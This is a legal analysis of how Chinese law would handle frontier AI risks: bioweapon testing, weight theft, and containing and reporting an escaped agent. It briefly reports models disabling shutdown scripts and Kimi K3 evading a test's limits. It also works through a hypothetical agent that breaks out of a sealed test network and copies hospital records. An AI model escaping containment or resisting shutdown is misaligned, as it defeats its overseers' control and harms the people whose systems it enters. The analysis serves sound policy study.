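For the first offence, the supplier must know what kind of tool it is providing, but prosecutors don't have to prove that it knew about a particular attack. The 2011 interpretation defines these tools by their functions, such as getting past security measures and taking data without permission. A prosecutor could argue that a strong hacking agent has these functions. But the word "specifically" probably protects general-purpose models, as it does under Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law.

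The second offence covers general-purpose models, because the tool need not be made for crime, but the prosecutor must prove that the developer knew what the customer was doing. A security team's report naming the customer and a hospital the customer was attacking would almost certainly be enough, though general awareness that some criminals use chatbots would hardly be.

Article 287-2 punishes people who knowingly provide technical support for online crime. Under a 2019 interpretation, courts can presume that a provider knew if it continues after a warning from regulators or fails to carry out its legal duties after receiving a complaint. The provider can rebut the presumption with evidence. A developer that ignored several warnings about the same account would therefore have difficulty denying knowledge, even without an internal report.

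Neither offence fits well when an agent attacks a network on its own initiative. Intrusion is an intentional crime, and the developer may not have intended it. Chinese criminal law punishes negligence only where a provision expressly allows it, and Article 285 doesn't.

#### Refusing to correct a security failure

Article 286-1 punishes network service providers that fail to perform their duties on information network security. A conviction requires several steps:

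1. The provider has a security duty under a law or an administrative regulation.
2. It fails to perform the duty.
3. A regulator orders it to correct the failure.
4. It refuses.
5. One of the listed consequences follows, such as the mass spread of illegal information, a serious leak of user information or another serious circumstance.

The maximum prison term is three years, and companies can also be fined. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the provider expected a particular disaster. The regulator's order describes the problem, so a company that has read it and done nothing can't plausibly claim ignorance.

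The first consequences listed concern content and user data, but under the 2019 interpretation, "other serious circumstances" include repeated refusals within two years, the use of a service for network attacks that seriously affect production or daily life, and serious damage to networks for public services such as energy, finance and health care. For example, the CAC could order a developer under Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law to repair weak access controls on its agents. If the developer refused and hackers used the agents to disable a hospital network, the developer's managers could face prosecution.

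The first step excludes most rules written for AI, including the Interim Measures, the ethics measures and GB/T 45654-2025, so a developer that defied an order based only on one of these texts wouldn't commit this crime. Refusing to test a model for pathogen knowledge is not a crime under Article 286-1, because no law or administrative regulation clearly requires the test.

### Civil liability

Under civil law, a person who suffers harm can sue even if no regulator identified the danger in advance, and the court then decides whether the developer should have behaved differently. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide judges in such cases. The opinion doesn't have the legal force of a formal judicial interpretation, so liability still comes from the Civil Code and other laws.

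The opinion mostly covers everyday subjects. Yicai's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) mentions deepfakes, invasions of privacy, algorithmic price discrimination and autonomous vehicle accidents. The list does not include biological weapons or escaped agents, so a court facing such a case would have to reason from general principles.

#### Fault and the safe harbour

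Liability for generative AI is generally based on fault. In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that there is no liability without fault, and that this keeps excessive legal risk from discouraging innovation. It is therefore not enough for a victim to show that a model caused the harm.

The opinion also borrows the "safe harbour" rule from internet law, under which a provider can avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after a complaint. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), a provider that fails to act in time after a complaint can be liable, and a user who deliberately induces a model to generate harmful content can be liable too.

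Si Yanli, an official of the court's research office, defended the rule by pointing out that providers can hardly foresee what users will type and can't review every result. This is a good argument about defamation, because a company can't know that a sentence about an unknown person in Chengdu is false until that person complains.

The argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Although a developer can't predict each question, it can expect that somebody will eventually ask a capable model about pathogens, and it can test the answers before release. A complaint also comes too late if the first sign of harm is an outbreak, or if the weights are already public. A court that took Si's reasons seriously would have good grounds not to extend the safe harbour to these cases.

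#### Safety standards as evidence of fault

Shen's and Si's published remarks don't settle whether a developer is at fault for ignoring a safety standard. An earlier case suggests that it could be, because the court used regulatory duties to decide how careful a private company should have been. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard a claim against an AI service that generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman without permission. The court found the service at fault partly because it lacked a complaints channel, adequate warnings to users and labels on its pictures, all of which the rules on AI services required.

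A similar argument based on a recommended standard would be weaker but still credible. Failing to follow the standard wouldn't prove fault by itself. But if nearly every large developer protects its training computers as GB/T 45654-2025 recommends, a developer that doesn't will struggle to convince a judge that it took ordinary care.

The 2026 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists the theft of model weights and describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, so a developer can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen these events. A judge could accept the framework as evidence without treating it as binding.

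Standards can also protect developers. A company that had passed the filing assessment might present the result as proof of reasonable care, even if the assessment did not cover the danger that caused the harm. A sensible court would check whether it did, but judges without technical training may find the official result persuasive anyway.

Even a victim who proves a clear breach must also prove that it caused the harm. After a biological attack, the victim would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model, that its answers made a difference, and that proper testing would have led the developer to block them. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. The developer would also blame the attacker, who acted deliberately.

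#### Defective products

Victims would have an easier case if the model counted as a product. The Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products without requiring victims to prove fault, and the Product Quality Law treats failure to meet national or industry standards for health and safety as a defect. A developer's failure to meet a relevant standard could then decide the case.

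The fault rule makes this route unpromising against an online chatbot. Free model weights are also a poor fit, because the Product Quality Law covers goods made for sale. The route is more promising for a model inside a physical machine, such as a household robot, because the robot is a product whatever software controls it.

#### Stopping harm before it happens

Chinese courts can also order someone to stop an act that is about to violate personality rights. Shen describes these injunctions as a remedy for when a judgment would come too late, and the opinion applies them to AI. The typical applicant is someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake.

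The Civil Code protects life and health as personality rights, so a person could in theory ask a court to stop the release of a model that helps people spread disease. The applicant would have to show that the release was unlawful and was about to harm them in particular. Hardly anyone outside the developer would have the test results to support such a claim, and the developer may never have run the tests.

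## Which provisions regulators have used against AI services

Chinese regulators have acted against AI services mostly for producing prohibited content, skipping the security assessment or leaving out labels. They have usually cited the 2023 Interim Measures, the labelling rules or the Cybersecurity Law as a whole. None of the cases in the CAC's main enforcement notices of 2026 concerns a model that could help an attacker or escape human control.

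### Ten actions against AI services

App stores can enforce the rules before any regulator issues a penalty. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) quotes the operator as saying that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China. The operator referred developers to the deep synthesis rules.

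Official notices and news reports from September 2025 onwards describe ten actions by the authorities themselves:

| Date reported | Authority | Service | Conduct | Rules cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAC | Zhejiang technology company | Safety assessment for synthetic media | Deep synthesis rules | Enforcement case |
| December 2025 | Chongqing internet regulator | AI platform in Rongchang district | Prohibited chat output; weak security and moderation systems | Cybersecurity rules | Administrative penalties |
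| Undated | Chongqing internet regulators | Four AI providers | Illegal generative services and content | Generative AI rules; Cybersecurity Law | Penalties |
| January 2026 | Cyberspace authorities | Beijing app with AI avatars | Excessive data collection | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law | Correction order, warning, fine |
| March 2026 | Wuxi internet regulator | Generative AI provider | No registration or safety evaluation | Registration requirements | Summons |
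| April 2026 | CAC and local offices | CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina | Poor labelling | Cybersecurity Law; Interim Measures; labelling rules | Summons, correction order, warning |
| September 2026 | Local CAC offices | AI agents on several platforms | Sexual content and content harmful to minors | None named | Warning, fine, removal or closure for those that refused to correct |
| September 2026 | CAC | Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot | Content harmful to minors | None named | Told to check themselves |
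| September 2026 | CAC | Sichuan company's mini-program | No labels; assessment requirements not met | Deep synthesis, labelling and assessment rules | Ordered offline |
| September 2026 | Local CAC office | Jiangsu company's two websites | No security assessment | Interim Measures; assessment rules | Correction order, warning |

The Rongchang platform may also be one of the four Chongqing providers, in which case there were nine actions.

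#### Missing assessments

The Jiangsu company's websites passed users' questions to several large models through their APIs. The CAC included the company in its list of ten typical cases published on 15 September, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* reports that the previous year's list included a case about the safety assessment for deep synthesis. MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) reports that the provider in Wuxi had neither registered its application nor assessed its safety.

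Regulators will punish a company for skipping an assessment whether or not anyone has been hurt, which is useful for frontier safety. But the assessment doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC described the danger in the Jiangsu case as a "content security risk" (内容安全风险). The Wuxi regulator did mention cybersecurity risks, but it objected to the missing registration and evaluation, not to anything the model could do.

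#### Missing labels

The best-known companies to face action over labels were the operators of three ByteDance products. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, describes the products as a video editor, an app for chatting with virtual characters, and a platform for generating images and video. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules among the rules the operators broke.

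Jiang mentions no fine on the companies but reports "strict penalties on responsible personnel". This may only mean that the companies had to discipline their own staff, because the CAC used a similar phrase in its notice on the Jiangsu case to describe what it ordered that company to do.

The CAC treated the Sichuan company more harshly, ordering its WeChat mini-program offline. The program offered AI chat and image generation, but the company had put neither visible labels on its output nor hidden labels in the files. The three sets of rules that the CAC named rank too low in the legal hierarchy to create suspension of business as a penalty, though its notice also refers to unnamed "other" provisions. In practice, regulators seem able to impose stronger measures under these rules than the penalty articles suggest, at least against a small company.

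The CAC fined neither of the two AI companies on its September list, but it fined six of the other eight organisations. Those six had broken laws on networks, data or personal information, which set substantial fines, while the AI companies had mainly broken departmental rules. The AI cases may also have been less serious.

#### Content and personal data

In Rongchang, the operator had not set up the required cybersecurity and content moderation systems, and its chat function produced prohibited material (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025)). This case comes closest to combining content control with network security. The action against the four providers was based on both the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law (MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*, drawing on a half-yearly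 enforcement update).

Regulators were gentler with the companies behind the largest chatbots. According to *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026), a report by the news outlet 羊城派, officials urged ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (Ernie Bot) to inspect their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. The instruction was informal and did not cite any provision that the companies had broken.

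The Beijing app recorded which other apps its users installed and removed, even while it ran in the background. People's Daily reported that it also required unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI avatars. The violation would have been the same if the app had used no AI.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC runs special campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). It began the 2026 campaign on AI in April, in coordination with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) lists apps that violate privacy and intellectual property rights among the campaign's targets. The CAC published results for the first phase in July and for the second in September.

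| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filtering, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake online engagement |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

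The figure of 5.61 million must cover only the campaign's second phase, because the first phase alone removed more than that. 羊城派 presents it as the total for the whole campaign, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) does not mention that there were two phases.

The Cyberspace Administration of China had filed or registered only 2,200 services by the end of October, so most of the 14,000 products in the first phase can't have been on its register. Many of the products were probably small apps, or agents that users had built on somebody else's platform.

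The second phase mainly targeted what people published. Six of the CAC's seven groups of examples were social media accounts, such as ones that used AI to rewrite classic novels grotesquely or to invent disasters. Only the seventh group concerned AI products, namely AI agents that produced sexual and harmful content.

Other authorities have also pursued users. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists police cases over AI-made rumours and a fake police interview. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports the Beijing market regulator's first case over advertising with AI-forged images of famous people. On 6 November 2026, China News Service reported that the CAC was again acting against AI impersonation of public figures. A developer can learn from these cases what its users may not publish, but little about how to test or guard its model.

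The first phase dealt more directly with developers' work. The CAC took down nine open-source datasets without giving its reasons or a legal basis, which shows that it is willing to act against publicly available training material. It also targeted data poisoning, and credited DeepSeek with building checks for malicious samples into its data collection. The CAC did not distinguish between poisoning that makes a model give false answers and poisoning that plants a dangerous hidden behaviour.

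One item in the first-phase notice concerns a cyber capability. The CAC commended MiniMax, a Chinese developer, for detecting and blocking people who used AI to write viruses and phishing software. It did not report punishing any company for failing to do this.

### Network and data security cases

Most cases in which regulators enforce the general security duties don't mention AI, but they are a fair guide to how regulators might treat a developer with badly protected model weights. Two police cases in Fujian province, reported in 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), are unusually helpful because the notice cites individual articles of law.

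In Ningde, a company's poor management could have let unauthorised people reach its core equipment. The police acted without waiting for a theft. They cited Articles 23 and 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, warned the company and set a deadline for repairs, but did not fine it. An AI laboratory whose staff could walk up to the servers that hold its weights would be in a similar position.

The Xiamen case may matter more for testing. The police gave a company a warning under Articles 27 and 45 of the Data Security Law for starting to use a warehouse management system without completing its safeguards or assessing its security risks. Article 27 doesn't expressly require an assessment before launch, so the police seem to read it fairly broadly. But the missing safeguards would probably have been enough to justify the warning, and the missing assessment concerned security, not capabilities.

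Regulators fine organisations that leave known problems unfixed. A hospital in Henan on the CAC's September list had been told to repair its systems. When inspectors returned, they found 700 vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. The CAC's local office fined both the hospital and the manager responsible, although there is no mention of a leak in the notice.

Authorities also punish failures to report cyber incidents, though neither of the following cases involved AI. A Shanghai electronics company on the same list was fined for failing to activate its emergency plan in time and to notify the authorities promptly after attackers put malicious code on its website. In *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security describes a credit centre in Nanchang that failed in the same way after criminals used its system to send over 140,000 gambling messages. The police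 penalised the centre and its manager.

#### Police inspections of AI models

In 2026 the police also inspected AI models and services already on the CAC's register. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported on 6 December in *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) that most operators still focused their protective efforts on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over outputs and over how data was moved and used.

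IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reported that more than 60% of the companies had problems with training data. The article's AI-generated summary adds that over 200 AI services had not applied the ranked protection system. If that is right, those services plainly breached Article 23, and their number is equal to roughly a tenth of the services on the CAC's register.

The bureau wrote that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. This should make it harder for a developer to use a completed filing as evidence of reasonable care in a civil case. The bureau also warned that a written policy may count against a company that can't prove it followed the policy. If a developer publishes a plan for controlling its agents and then ignores it, the plan could therefore count against the developer in an inspection.

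Some of the bureau's advice could extend to dangerous capabilities. The bureau wants companies to recognise the intent behind high-risk requests, block them, and check the purpose of sensitive questions. A request for help with a nerve agent would seem to qualify. But this is advice, and the bureau reported no penalties for ignoring it.

### How many cases concern capability risk

Four of the ten actions against AI services were mainly about content, three about missing assessments or registration, two about labels and one about personal data. None was about a model's ability to help with a cyber or biological attack, or about loss of control.

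Enforcement of data law has had similar priorities. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, identifies three for 2026: transfers of personal information abroad, data collection by apps and the software components inside them, and data security incidents. Warnings to users about the OpenClaw agent were probably the closest officials came to responding to loss of control.

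One explanation is that the authorities have no convenient provision to cite for a dangerous capability. Another is that no case has seemed serious enough to them. The CAC's September list includes nothing like the Kimi K3 episode, but that episode happened only the month before. The published cases can't show which explanation is right.

### Limits of the published record

The authorities deliberately publish only a tiny selection of cases. The police handled 38,000 administrative cases over failures to protect networks, data and personal information in their 2026 campaign, and their September notice described ten cases. The CAC's first-phase notice identified none of the 14,000 products the agency had dealt with. Officials presumably choose cases that ordinary companies can learn from, and very few of those companies would learn anything from a case about weapons knowledge in a frontier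 model.

If officials had privately asked a developer to delay a model because it was too good at finding vulnerabilities, both sides would also have reasons to keep quiet, since announcing it would reveal to attackers what the model could do. The CAC reported that its Guangdong office had used interviews during the campaign, but not what officials discussed. The absence of published cases is therefore much better evidence about formal penalties than about informal pressure.

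Even the published cases often omit the company's name, the size of the fine and the article the company violated. The CAC normally cites whole laws, so nobody can tell from its notices how often it uses a particular duty in the Cybersecurity Law, or whether Article 20 has influenced a decision.

The amended law had been in force for less than a year when these notices appeared, and some of the conduct began before it took effect. The Shanghai electronics company, for example, had neglected a weak administrator password since 2020. In the Ningde case, police cited the amended law's article numbers, but they could have given the same warning under the old text.

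## Three frontier safety duties tested against existing law

Chinese law already requires developers to protect their model weights. It covers part of what a developer must do after an agent escapes, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a general-purpose model could help with biological weapons. The three cases below show how these results follow from the five questions about enforceability: whom a provision binds, what it requires, whether the risk fits the law's definitions, which penalty follows and who may add detail.

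| Duty | Closest provision | Party bound | Highest fine on a company | Other sanctions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons before publishing weights | Science and Technology Progress Law, Article 103 (ethics review) | Research institutes, universities, companies | None set | Correction order; in serious cases, publicity and exclusion from state-funded research | Absent |
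| Contain an escaped agent and report the escape | Cybersecurity Law, Article 27 | Network operators | RMB 10 million | Correction order; warning; fines on managers | Binding now, if the harm is serious enough and in mainland China |
| Protect weights from theft | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Network operators | RMB 10 million | Correction order; warning; fines on managers | Binding now |
| Protect weights from theft | Data Security Law, Article 27 | Data handlers | RMB 2 million | Suspension of business; loss of licences | Binding now |

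### Testing for help with biological weapons

#### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai (Zhipu) announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

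*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists Z.ai's safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect a service that Z.ai runs itself. Someone who downloads the weights can leave both out and try to train away the refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

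No Chinese law seems to have required the delay. Axios mentions no legal duty, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the two-week delay as Z.ai's own choice. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. If the law had required such delays, Moonshot would probably have announced one for Kimi K3, whose weights it had published less than three weeks earlier.

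The timing of the export rules supports the same conclusion. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written while officials were still discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models, found reports of meetings but no published regulation. The commerce ministry's registration duty began only on 16 October, two months after Z.ai's announcement.

Informal pressure is harder to rule out. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. A company that attended such a meeting had good reason to look careful. But officials worried about foreign access would hardly have accepted worldwide release after a two-week wait. Webster wrote three days after the announcement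 that cyber risks might push Beijing to control open models more tightly, but evidently hadn't done so yet.

The Cybersecurity Law did apply when Z.ai opened a website that same day listing more than 2,400 security flaws its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Under Article 28, anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities must follow the state's rules on disclosure. Article 65 sets fines of up to RMB 1 million for violations, and up to RMB 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe. Z.ai therefore had clearer legal duties when publishing the details of any one flaw than when publishing a model that can search for flaws.

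#### The same developer and a biological test

Suppose Z.ai's next model is unusually good at biology, and the company plans to publish the weights without checking whether the model helps people make pathogens.

Many provisions bind Z.ai because it operates networks, handles data and does research. But nothing in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the 2023 Interim Measures requires a developer to test a model's knowledge of viruses, and the Measures probably don't apply to posting weights anyway. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law doesn't create this duty either, since it sets no detailed compliance obligations, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* also finds.

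The ethics review under Article 103 of the Science and Technology Progress Law takes place before the project starts, when there is no model to test. A review committee could approve the training on condition that Z.ai runs a pathogen test before release. Z.ai would then have a specific instruction, although from a committee it had probably set up itself. The law sets no fine for ignoring that instruction.

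Under the Biosecurity Law, a developer that tests its model thoroughly may face more requirements than one that never tests. To learn whether a model's instructions work, a developer might hire a laboratory to follow some of the harmless steps. That work could well count as biotechnology research, which requires a risk classification and sometimes official approval.

A lawyer for the regulator would probably start with Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law, which forbids anyone to assist, by any means, in developing biological weapons. The lawyer would argue that publishing the weights assists whoever later misuses them, and that a developer that chose not to look for the danger can't plead ignorance.

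Z.ai's lawyer would answer that nobody can assist someone they have never heard of, which is the more natural reading of Article 61. Z.ai's position would look much worse if it had run the test, seen alarming results and published anyway, so a cautious lawyer might even advise against testing.

GLM-5.3 could still matter in a later claim for compensation. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as its predecessor and that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. A judge deciding whether the company was at fault for a biological disaster could reasonably ask why, after one such surprise, it hadn't checked the next model for others. The staged release also showed that a two-week wait is feasible for a Chinese developer. But a claimant could make this argument only after someone has suffered harm.

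The October export rules would now affect a release like GLM-5.3, and the biomedical part of the draft catalogue covers some technologies related to pathogenic microorganisms. But the information MOFCOM lists for registration doesn't include test results. The ministry can require registration in other situations by issuing a notice, but that power concerns which exports companies must register, so it would be hard to derive a testing duty from it.

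Existing law therefore does not require companies to test whether a general-purpose model could help with biological weapons. Such a duty is arguable for a model built specially for biology, because the ministries could treat its training as biotechnology research and demand a risk assessment if they rated that research high-risk or medium-risk. The company could still dispute whether the assessment had to cover misuse of the finished model by third parties.

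### Containing and reporting an escaped agent

Suppose a developer in Beijing is testing an unreleased agent on security tasks in a sealed-off network. Without being told to, the agent escapes, enters a hospital's database in Wuhan and copies the records of 1.5 million patients to a server the developer controls. The case is plausible, since The Straits Times published a report that Kimi K3 had evaded the limits of a British test in August 2026.

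Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law does well on all five questions. The developer is a network operator, and an inspector can check whether it activated an emergency plan, took remedial measures and sent a report. An intrusion clearly falls within the law's definition of cybersecurity. Article 61 sets the fine, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has specified the reporting details.

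With 1.5 million patients affected, the leak is a "relatively major" incident, so the developer would have to make its first report within four hours under the CAC's measures. If the agent had copied 50,000 records and done little other damage, the incident would probably be "general", and the developer would probably not have to report it under the measures.

#### Whose incident it is

The company's lawyer would say that the incident happened on the hospital's network and that reporting it is the hospital's job. Article 44 does require the hospital, as a network operator, to report leaks of personal information. The regulator's lawyer would reply that Article 27 applies when "incidents endangering cybersecurity occur" and isn't limited to incidents on the operator's own network. The escape also began with a failure in the developer's test environment.

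The regulator should win this argument. The hospital may know only that somebody copied its records. The developer is probably the only one who knows that an AI agent did it, and is best placed to find out whether the agent also entered other systems. A reporting duty that applied only to the victim would leave out the facts that matter most for AI safety.

The dispute is harder to resolve if the hospital is in Singapore. At least one law firm reads the reporting measures as covering only incidents within China's borders. The regulator could argue that the sealed-off network was in Beijing and failed there, but the company could reply that its own servers ran normally and all the damage was abroad.

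#### What counts as containment

The company and the regulator would also disagree about when the agent is contained. The company might close the hole in its test network and restart the same agent the next morning, while the regulator might want the agent kept off until someone can explain why it left.

Article 57 would justify an order to shut down an agent that may still have access to outside systems. It is less clear that officials could forbid the company to use the model after the company has repaired the network. The company and the regulator would disagree about whether the repair had removed the danger or the model itself was still dangerous.

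TC260's report on agent security would help the regulator describe proper containment. According to AI Safety in China, its suggestions include limiting an agent's autonomy and having ways to intervene in a running system. The report isn't binding, but a developer that had done neither would find it harder to argue that it had taken suitable remedial measures.

The developer's response to discovering the intrusion could also change its legal position. Article 29 forbids intrusion into other people's networks. At first the developer can say the agent's behaviour was an accident, but that defence becomes much weaker if its engineers watch the agent copy patient records and let it continue because they want to see what it does next. The police could then punish both the company and the people responsible, or treat the matter as a crime.

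#### Before the agent escapes

Whether the developer must build a test environment that the agent can't leave depends on the phrase "other acts endangering cybersecurity" in Article 23, which can plausibly be read two ways. The article requires network operators to take technical measures against viruses, attacks, intrusions and such other acts. The regulator's lawyer would stress that an attack on someone else's network is also such an act. The company's lawyer would say that the article concerns only the operator's own network, because its opening gives its purpose as keeping networks safe from interference, damage and unauthorised access.

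If the firewall stops the agent, the developer has no incident to report. Article 56 gives officials a partial remedy: when the risk of incidents increases, authorities at provincial level or above may require "relevant departments, institutions, and personnel" to collect and report information. Officials could try to use this power to question every large developer after several blocked escapes, but they would first have to hear about those escapes, and a company might object that "institutions" doesn't cover private firms.

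#### Internal and public agents

The developer would have more duties if it had already offered the agent to the public and the agent generated text or other content covered by the Interim Measures.

| Duty | Agent used only inside the company | Agent offered to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, remedy and incident report (Cybersecurity Law, Article 27) | Binding | Binding |
| Fix flaws, inform users and report (Cybersecurity Law, Article 24) | Absent | Binding for ordinary security flaws; arguable for a tendency to escape |
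| Stop users who act illegally and report them (Interim Measures, Article 14) | Absent | Binding |
| Explain training data and algorithms to inspectors (Interim Measures, Article 19) | Absent | Binding |
| Ethics review of the project (Science and Technology Progress Law, Article 103) | Binding | Binding |

Article 24 makes the biggest difference, because it could require the developer to fix the agent for all its customers even if only one customer's copy had caused trouble. It wouldn't cover an internal agent, which the company doesn't provide to anyone. This limit fits the risk poorly, because a company is likely to use its newest agent internally first, when it knows least about how the agent behaves.

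If a customer had told the public agent to hack the hospital, Article 14 of the Interim Measures would require the company to act against the customer and inform the authorities. If the agent had done it unprompted, the company's duties would again depend on how Articles 24 and 27 of the Cybersecurity Law are interpreted, which is open to argument.

Existing law already requires containment and reporting once an escape has done enough harm in mainland China, whether the agent is internal or public. It arguably also imposes duties to prevent the escape and to report harm abroad, but it imposes no standing duty to report near misses.

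### Protecting weights from theft

Z.ai held GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing it because it considered the model too dangerous to publish immediately. Theft of the weights in that time would have defeated the purpose of the delay. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law both required Z.ai to protect the files during those weeks, but after publication the weights were no longer secret.

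The duty is easy to establish, because Z.ai is both a network operator and a data handler. If Z.ai rented its servers from a cloud company, both companies would be network operators. Each might blame the other for a theft, but neither could claim that the law didn't apply to it.

#### How much protection is enough

Neither law specifies whether a developer must be able to keep out only amateur hackers or also foreign intelligence services. A lawyer for the regulator would argue for a high rank under the ranked protection system and quote Z.ai's own warnings about the model's abilities.

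The company's lawyer would have an unusually good reply, which is that Z.ai was going to give the same weights to everyone within two weeks, so their secrecy can hardly have been vital to national security. The regulator could answer that defenders needed those two weeks to repair their systems. That answer seems right for GLM-5.3, but it gets weaker as the release date approaches. The dispute doesn't arise for a developer that keeps its best model closed.

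#### Which fine applies

The RMB 10 million maximum may not apply to a typical theft, because it requires *exceptionally severe* consequences. Article 61, in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's text, gives "large-scale data leakage" as an example of *severe* consequences, for which the maximum is RMB 2 million.

The company's lawyer would therefore argue that stolen weights are at most a large data leak. The lawyer might add that the leak isn't large-scale, because the CAC's reporting thresholds for personal data leaks are based on the number of people affected, and model weights aren't a set of personal records. The regulator would reply that data leaks are only an example in the law, and that losing a model capable of attacking infrastructure is worse than most leaks. The regulator's case would be much stronger if someone had already used the stolen model in such an attack.

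Before any theft, the Data Security Law is harsher than the Cybersecurity Law, since its minimum immediate fine equals the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law, officials can impose only one fine for the same conduct and must use the provision with the higher amount.

The duty to protect weights is binding now, but the level of protection it requires is arguable. A developer with ordinary commercial security would have a fair chance of defending that security as adequate.

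### The fines compared with revenue

In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu reported revenue of about RMB 312 million for 2024. The highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law, RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million), would have been roughly 3% of that. The more likely maximum for a theft of weights, RMB 2 million, would have been about 0.6%.

Comparing the fine with Zhipu's revenue overstates its weight, because the company was spending far more than it earned. Its research and development cost about RMB 2.2 billion in 2024, or RMB 6 million a day, so the highest fine, RMB 10 million, would have equalled less than two days of that spending. These figures date from before the listing, and the company is probably larger now. For Alibaba, which has revenue of around RMB 1 trillion a year, the same fine is about 0.001% of annual revenue.

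A developer can face far larger fines for mishandling users' personal data than for failing to prevent the theft of its model, because fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can rise with turnover, while fines for poor network security cannot.

The fine alone therefore gives a large developer little reason to pay for protection against a well-equipped intruder. The possible suspension of its business and the personal fines on its managers may give it a stronger reason.

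## How a missing duty could be created

Existing law doesn't require anyone to test whether a general-purpose model could help with biological weapons. The CAC could write such a duty into a departmental rule within months, but the fine for ignoring it would be trivial. A mandatory national standard would probably take longer, though it could in principle keep an untested service off the market. Only a law or a State Council regulation could impose a penalty that a large developer would notice.

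| Route | Recent example | First public draft | In force | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental rule | Measures on AI companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | Warning, criticism, fine of up to RMB 100,000 (RMB 200,000 in some harmful cases) |
| Mandatory standard | GB 45438-2025 on AI labels | September 2024 | September 2025 | None of its own |
| Administrative regulation | Network Data Security Management Regulations | November 2021 | January 2025 | Any except detention, within the limits of existing laws |
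| Amendment of a law | Cybersecurity Law | September 2022 | January 2026 | Any |
| New law | Data Security Law | July 2020 | September 2021 | Any |

These dates understate how long a new law takes, because they leave out the work before publication. The State Council's plan for 2023 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but no such draft has been published yet.

### A departmental rule

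The measures on AI companions show how much the CAC can do under existing laws. The CAC and four other agencies issued them 15 weeks after publishing a draft. According to AI Safety in China, the final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and need a parent's consent before serving a child under 14.

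The agencies also dropped a draft requirement, disliked by companies, that a human take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final text instead calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, the original requirement would have been difficult to carry out at scale. Developers would probably make the same objection to a rule that a person must always be ready to take over from an AI agent.

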